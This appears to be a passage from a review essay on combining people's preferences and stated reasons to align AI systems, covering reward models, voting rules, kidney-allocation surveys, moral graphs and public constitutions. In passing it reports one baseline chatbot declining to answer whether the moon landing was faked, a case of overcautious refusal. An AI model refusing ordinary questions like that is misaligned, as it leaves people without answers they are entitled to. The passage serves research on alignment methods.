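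Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. This method trains a chatbot so that, on average, no alternative chatbot would beat it in people's comparisons. Standard reward-model training does worse. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, its distortion grows at least linearly and at most quadratically in β. With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially, because the scores may be inaccurate for exactly the responses the chatbot is allowed to give.

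These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires a large mismatch between the responses people compared and those the starting model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the two match. The guarantees also cover only the average. In the exam example, Nash learning always picks A because A beats each alternative, so 45% of people always get the response they like least.

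### When a model reverses a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one response to another, the Borda count ranks the preferred response higher. A reward model may not, because it can't give each response an independent score. It has to score new responses, so it bases its scores on features that many responses share.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that are weighted sums of fixed features. They proved that the Bradley–Terry method and a broad family of similar methods violate two axioms in this setting. Pareto optimality requires the model to rank one response above another whenever everyone does. If the majority's preferences form a ranking that the features allow, pairwise majority consistency requires the model to reproduce it.

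A small example shows how this can happen. Everyone values accuracy, but 75% of people like long responses and 25% like short ones. Specifically, the first group gives length and accuracy weights of 1 and 1, and the second gives them −2 and 1. They compare every pair of these four responses:

| Response | Length | Accuracy | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and accurate | 2 | 1 | 1.414 |
| Long and very slightly less accurate | 2 | 0.99 | 1.416 |
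| Medium and accurate | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Short and inaccurate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives length a weight of 0.81 and accuracy a weight of −0.21. It therefore scores a long response above an equally long but slightly more accurate one, even though everyone prefers the more accurate one.

The two groups disagree about every pair except the twins, and in each of those pairs 75% choose the longer response. The model fits each of these pairs best when the gap between the two responses' scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. If it used length alone, the gap between the long responses and the short one would be too big. A negative weight on accuracy shrinks that gap. It also makes the model wrong about the twins, but they differ so little that the error hardly affects the fit.

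Assuming fixed features is a simplification, because developers usually train the features along with the weights. Halpern and colleagues cite later work that found the same failure in richer classes of models. Perfect unanimity is rare in real data, but it is the clearest signal a survey can give, and a method that can reverse a unanimous preference may also mishandle weaker agreement.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms by building a ranking from majority contests and never contradicting a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that still violates the axioms, but less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model.

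### Why one answer per person can't reveal inequality

A designer may care about more than average utility. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but a designer who dislikes inequality would choose the first.

Developers often can't make this choice because they don't record who gave which answer, so they effectively have only one comparison per person. An even split could then mean either indifference or strong disagreement, as with the two kidney patients. Asking each person two related questions can distinguish these cases, because a person's second answer tends to fit the first in a divided population but is random in an indifferent one.

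Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that when people have linear utilities, one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility, but not to learn how widely utilities vary. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of people's utility weights, given enough people. One graded question, which people answer only if they strongly prefer an option, is also enough.

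The result about averages seems to contradict Gölz and colleagues, who proved that one comparison per person can't identify the best average. The two papers make different assumptions about how utility compares between people. Ge and colleagues give everyone's weights the same overall length, so nobody can care more than anyone else about everything at once. They also assume that researchers can find a pair of options that differ in any chosen direction. Gölz and colleagues allow a few people to have far more at stake than the rest. In the linear model, researchers supply Harsanyi's missing information themselves when they fix the length of the weights.

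Developers could easily keep track of who answered and ask each person at least two questions, but they would still have to decide how much inequality to accept.

### Distributions instead of single scores

One fix is to represent the disagreement in the model. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to output a probability distribution over each response's utility instead of a single score. Developers can treat a wide distribution as a sign that hidden context matters.

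They tested this on a dataset in which people had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They then measured how often each model ranked a harmful response above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
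| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of utilities, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of utilities, using a near-worst value | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each response near the bottom of its learned range, not from learning the range alone. Scoring this way penalizes responses that do well by one standard and badly by another. It worked because harmfulness should usually count against a response however helpful it is. When people disagree, the same method gives a small group of objectors something close to a veto. The experiment tested conflicting instructions, not conflicting moral views, so it doesn't show whether people would accept the result.

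In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) fitted the earlier kidney survey responses with a model in which the weights for age, drinking and cancer vary from person to person according to a distribution. Each time a patient and donor joined the simulated exchange, the program drew a random set of weights from this distribution and used it to rank possible recipients of that donor's kidney. The program still achieved the largest possible number of transplants.

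The typical recipient ranked 3.24 out of eight in the randomly drawn preferences, compared with 3.66 under the single scores and 4.06 when the program ignored preferences. This measure favors the random draws, because the program used them to choose recipients. More importantly, patients with unpopular profiles did better than under the single scores, since some draws favored them. However, two identical patients can fare differently because the program happened to draw different weights.

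### Separate models and other voting rules

Developers can also fit a separate reward model to each group of people with similar views. For the exam question, a chatbot with two reward models could show users the response each model scores highest, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random with probability proportional to the size of its group. Halpern and colleagues describe all of these options, along with models tailored to individual users. They warn that tailoring can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

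*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that sorts people into groups and learns how each group weighs a shared list of values. The method was tested in artificial environments. It assumes that people largely agree on what each value means and disagree only about its importance, which may not hold for values such as fairness.

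Separate models of different people's values suit chatbots, which can answer each user differently. But a hospital can give a kidney to only one patient, so someone still has to combine the models to choose who receives it.

A voting rule called maximal lotteries avoids some of the problems with the Borda count. It selects a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, if there is one, and randomizes if majority preferences form a cycle. For a single prompt, Nash learning amounts to this rule. Exact duplicates of a response don't affect the outcome, but near-duplicates still can. Another remedy for duplicates is to keep the Bradley–Terry model and give less weight to responses that are similar to many others. Halpern and colleagues point out that designers then have to define similarity, and the definition can change the result.

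An objective can also protect individuals directly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) models the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Standard training and maximizing average utility both left some of them worse off. Setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone prevented this, but the average fell as the minimum rose. The paper also found that people in the Moral Machine and chatbot data disagreed about which features were good or bad, whereas people in the kidney and food donation data mostly disagreed about how much each feature should count. Averaging is easier to defend in the second case, because both sides can recognize a compromise between "somewhat important" and "very important".

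### Who answers and who picks the rule

The result depends on both the rule and the people sampled. In the exam example, A wins under majority rule if more than half the sample supports it, but under the Borda count it needs more than two thirds. A developer who recruits a sample in which 70% support A will therefore get A under either rule, but with 60% support, A wins under majority rule and B wins under the Borda count.

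Freedman acknowledges that the online workers in the kidney survey don't represent society, and suggests giving more say to doctors, policymakers and people who take part in kidney exchanges. WeBuildAI instead surveyed the people its decisions affect. Both approaches require deciding how much each group should count, because a few dozen staff and volunteers could easily outnumber the recipients. Researchers also face this decision when they choose whom to ask next. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to allocate a limited number of comparisons when the goal is to reduce inequality between groups as well as raise average welfare.

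In all these projects, the designers chose the aggregation rule. They could put the rule to a vote, but they would need a rule for counting that vote, and people who expect to be in the minority would have good reason to object to a simple majority. Asking the public about written principles, as OpenAI has done, has the same problem, since someone still has to decide how much agreement is enough to change a principle.

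Designers can apply several rules to the same answers before choosing a rule. If majority contests, the Borda count and a minimum level of welfare all favor the same option, the choice of rule doesn't affect the decision. If they conflict, the designers can show the people affected which groups would gain and lose under each rule, and ask them to judge those results instead of the formula.

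## Eliciting reasons and principles in words

Voting rules and averages treat people who give the same answers as if they agreed. Suppose Maria and Tom must each choose who gets a kidney. Patient A would gain 20 years of life and has no dependents, while patient B would gain 10 years and has two. Both choose B, Maria because she doesn't want two children to lose a parent, and Tom because he thinks people who raise children earn some priority. A new patient, C, would also gain 10 years, but C's two children have grown up and support themselves. Maria would choose A over C because nobody depends on C, while Tom would choose C. A function of years and dependents describes C as (10, 0) and predicts that both will choose A.

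Researchers could add a feature for grown-up children, but they would have to think of it first. They could also ask Maria and Tom why they chose B and record their reasons. That used to take a trained interviewer and someone to read every transcript, but language models can now do both jobs cheaply.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a paper on social preferences, argues that asking people for their reasons is unnecessary because a good enough model can recover the values behind a choice from the choice itself. With Maria and Tom, this would work only after someone had asked them about a patient like C.

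### Interviews by language models

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes on one of three topics: which online articles they would like to read, what counts as a valid email address, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 asked one group open-ended questions, asked another yes-or-no questions, and invented cases for a third to judge. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. For the article topic only, two more groups labeled real examples, the usual choice-based method. The study had 388 participants.

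Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used the transcript, paragraph or labels to predict their answers. Li and colleagues measured how much and how quickly this information raised the probability that GPT-4 assigned to each person's actual answer.

The interviews worked better than labeling examples for articles, especially when the questions were open-ended. The interviews also clearly worked better than knowing nothing about the person in the stolen bread task. Yes-or-no questions did better than written paragraphs, but with only 20 to 30 people per method, the difference could be due to chance. Nobody labeled examples in the moral task, so the direct evidence that interviews beat choices is limited to taste in articles. In the heart transplant study, language models that received people's written explanations did not beat linear weights.

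The transcripts show what a list of features can leave out. One participant would accept stealing bread to feed a family but not to get back at the company that made it. Another said it was wrong to take bread from a closed shop because the thief would damage the shop. That reason would not apply if the door were open, but no one could have learned this from a bare "no".

People can also misstate their own rules. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". On this topic, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information, though Li and colleagues say this could be noise. They found no sign that talking to GPT-4 changed people's views, since interviewed participants judged the new cases much as the paragraph writers did.

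### Values cards and the moral graph

An interviewer who asks about abortion may hear only a slogan. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) try to get past slogans by asking what people pay attention to when they choose. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion for choosing that is not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs a place that is open and wants one that suits an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion is a value under this definition.

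The 500 participants were Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4 asked the participant what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If the participant got stuck, GPT-4 asked about past choices or people the participant admired. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit. For the abortion question, one item was whether the chatbot could help the girl find people with more life experience. About 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who had started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

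Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about a person who moves from one value to another. Participants read three stories each and said whether the person had become wiser. If most of them said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values, 100 arrows and just one small cycle.

They ranked the values with PageRank, a method designed to rank web pages, in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that ranks highly. If people judge value 2 wiser than value 1, and value 3 wiser than value 2, then value 3 also gets some credit for the first judgment, which it would not get in an ordinary vote count.

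Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that this would bring out expertise without anyone having to name the experts. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, the participant had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "informed autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank order as more judgments came in, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question, and only about 13 of those 60 people had expressed that value.

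About 89% of participants thought their value ended up in a fair position. They also rated the process higher than similar samples rated two rounds of voting on short statements. But GPT-4 had written each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may be a response to persuasive writing, a risk Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers could measure this by showing other people a story in which the change runs the opposite way. If they approved of that one too, the arrow would be little evidence that one value is wiser than the other.

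### Values inferred from choices and explanations

Researchers can also collect choices and reasons together, then see where they conflict. In 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents to divide 100 points among six energy policies and invited them to explain their choices. Of the 1,376 participants, 876 wrote a total of 3,229 explanations. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024), Liscio, Siebert and colleagues used the data to estimate how each person ranked five values, such as cost-effectiveness, leadership and protecting the landscape.

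Their simplest method uses only the choices, scoring a value by adding up the points a person gave to every policy for which that value is relevant. Suppose a resident gives 60 points to a plan led by the municipality and 40 to large-scale generation at a few sites. Cost-effectiveness scores 100 because it is relevant to both plans, while leadership scores 60 because it is relevant only to the first. Cost-effectiveness was in fact relevant to all six policies, so this method ranked it first, or tied for first, for everybody.

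Another method gives priority to the explanations. If the only reason the resident gives for supporting the municipality's plan is that somebody has to take charge, the program stops counting those 60 points toward cost-effectiveness. The score for cost-effectiveness drops to 40, and leadership ranks above it.

Two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, a method that combined choices and explanations matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as a method that used choices alone. Explanations alone worked almost as well. However, the evaluators had read the same explanations that these methods used, and the researchers had picked pairs of values on which the methods disagreed, which made a large gap more likely. The evaluators also agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both judged,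 and nobody asked the participants which value mattered more to them.

Liscio and colleagues propose that a program question people whose choices and explanations conflict, starting with the largest conflicts. In a simulation using explanations that human readers had already labeled, this method improved the estimates no faster than picking participants at random.

### Public input on written principles

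A developer can ask the public to write the principles instead of inferring values from reasons. Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares responses according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 1,002 American adults help write one. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

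The researchers used the votes to sort participants into two opinion groups, then scored each statement by

group-aware consensus = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2).

A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other scores 0.72, just below the effective cutoff of 0.723. The researchers set that cutoff so that the public constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own, which had 95. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, though a majority in both groups was not enough to meet the cutoff. The cutoff also excluded any principle that one group mostly rejected, however much the other group cared about it.

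Huang and colleagues merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The one with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did about equally well at language and math. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. This fits the public's emphasis on objectivity, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that it was still an open question how closely such models follow a specific principle.

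Principles that win broad support can also be too vague to guide a chatbot. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of a principle in the public constitution under which the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities". They also describe a case where two principles conflict. When a parent has a child who refuses to take Ritalin, the chatbot is supposed to avoid giving medical advice but also to support life, liberty and personal security, and nothing determines which should take priority. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts to the model and say that resolving them will need much more human input.

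In its 2025 project, OpenAI asked participants to rank responses to specific prompts, explain their rankings and write criteria for a good response. It avoided asking about abstract principles. The company then tried two ways of turning the answers into changes to its Model Spec. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they would bring rankings based on the document closer to participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model judged whether participants' explanations supported them. The automated method missed that participants would want the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. The researcher noticed this, but one researcher can't read the explanations of a million people.

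The participants judged each prompt without weighing one principle against another. Someone might approve of a chatbot that writes erotica, for example, without considering children's safety. OpenAI's staff weighed such risks afterward and deferred or rejected some of the public's proposals. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

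### AI-mediated group statements

People who explain their reasons to one another may change their minds or find a compromise. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas, is designed to help small groups do this. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system works.

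Up to five people each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings, then shows the group either the winning statement or several of the top statements for members to rank. Members then write criticisms, and the system drafts and ranks a new set of statements. The whole process takes about 15 minutes.

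Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators a little more than 56% of the time, a modest lead over an even split, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The system needed seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. Groups were also less divided afterward. The initial statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight.

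Tessler and colleagues found that the simulated election contributed most to the system's success. Participants write prose, but the system picks the statement by combining rankings that a model predicts for them, using a rule to which all the usual voting theorems apply. The researchers chose rankings over scores partly to avoid comparing the strength of people's preferences and rewarding exaggeration.

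With a thousand participants, a search for broad approval might produce bland statements. Tessler and colleagues suggest splitting the participants into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then looking for agreement among groups of tables. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, but nobody has yet shown that this method works. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* attributes to Volpe the philosophical objection that deliberation should let people reason together freely, and optimizing for consensus may interfere with that.

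People still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. This saves effort, but a representative has to guess what its person would say when another participant raises a new point.

### Turning words back into numbers

All these methods convert words into rankings or scores. With a public constitution, a language model uses the constitution to choose between responses, a job people do in ordinary chatbot training. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest training a chatbot on the moral graph by rating how well each response follows the top value for its context. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' 2026 method builds on value inference and returns to pairwise comparisons. Their program uses judgments about which of two courses of action better serves each named value, and which is better overall, to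 fit a linear weight for each value.

Public debate can also produce a formal rule without using AI. Tessler and colleagues recount how patients, doctors and advocates spent 20 years revising the US system for allocating kidneys and ended up with an algorithm that weighs ten variables.

A hospital can't avoid this step, since it has to rank patients. We can tell from Maria's reason that children should count only while they depend on the patient, but not how many years of life they should outweigh. The moral graph deals with a conflict between two values by looking for a third that balances them. If there isn't one, it makes no recommendation, which would leave the hospital without an answer. This happened about 4% of the time.

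Flanigan and Si propose eliciting priorities in words and weights through comparisons. A program would ask Maria how the rule should behave, then show her pairs of patients and ask why she chose as she did. If an answer revealed a new priority, the program would add it to the list and reinterpret her earlier choices. They admit that turning her words into utility functions is "a key point of slippage", but reply that people probably don't have exact utilities for every possible rule anyway, and that a rough function built from priorities Maria named may be more faithful than a precise one built from features somebody else chose. She could also inspect the function and object that it still counts grown-up children.

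This advantage depends on the program interpreting her correctly. The language model that labeled values in the Dutch survey scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false labels. Tessler and colleagues warn that models may predict less accurately for people who write in nonstandard English, which would give those people less influence on the result. OpenAI says its ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec.

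The usual remedy is to show people the interpretation and let them correct it. Tessler and colleagues suggest doing this with the predicted rankings, and Klingefjord and colleagues did it with the values cards. OpenAI acknowledges that the only way to be sure would be to ask participants about each proposed change and its effects, but it did not check its final proposals with them.

### Whether people know their own reasons

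Tom may be wrong about why he chose B. Perhaps B reminded him of his father, and he came up with the principle about parents afterward. Liscio and colleagues cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argued in 2001 that moral choices come from intuition rather than reasoning. The kidney surveys also give some grounds to doubt people's explanations, since people with the steadiest answers tended to name more features than their choices reflected.

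Liscio and colleagues respond that they are not trying to explain individual moral decisions. They follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deliberating. On this view, Tom's explanation shows what he is prepared to defend, whatever caused his choice, and a public decision should rest on reasons people will defend.

This reply works well when people disapprove of their own choices. For example, a car that followed Moral Machine visitors' slider settings instead of their decisions would ignore social status. The reply works less well for the participant who stated a rule about email addresses and dropped it after seeing an exception. That person's choice was a better guide than the rule, which they had stated carelessly.

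Before relying on a stated reason, researchers can test it on a new case to find out which kind of conflict they face. If Tom hears about patient C and still prefers A, he can say whether he wants to give up his principle or change his choice.
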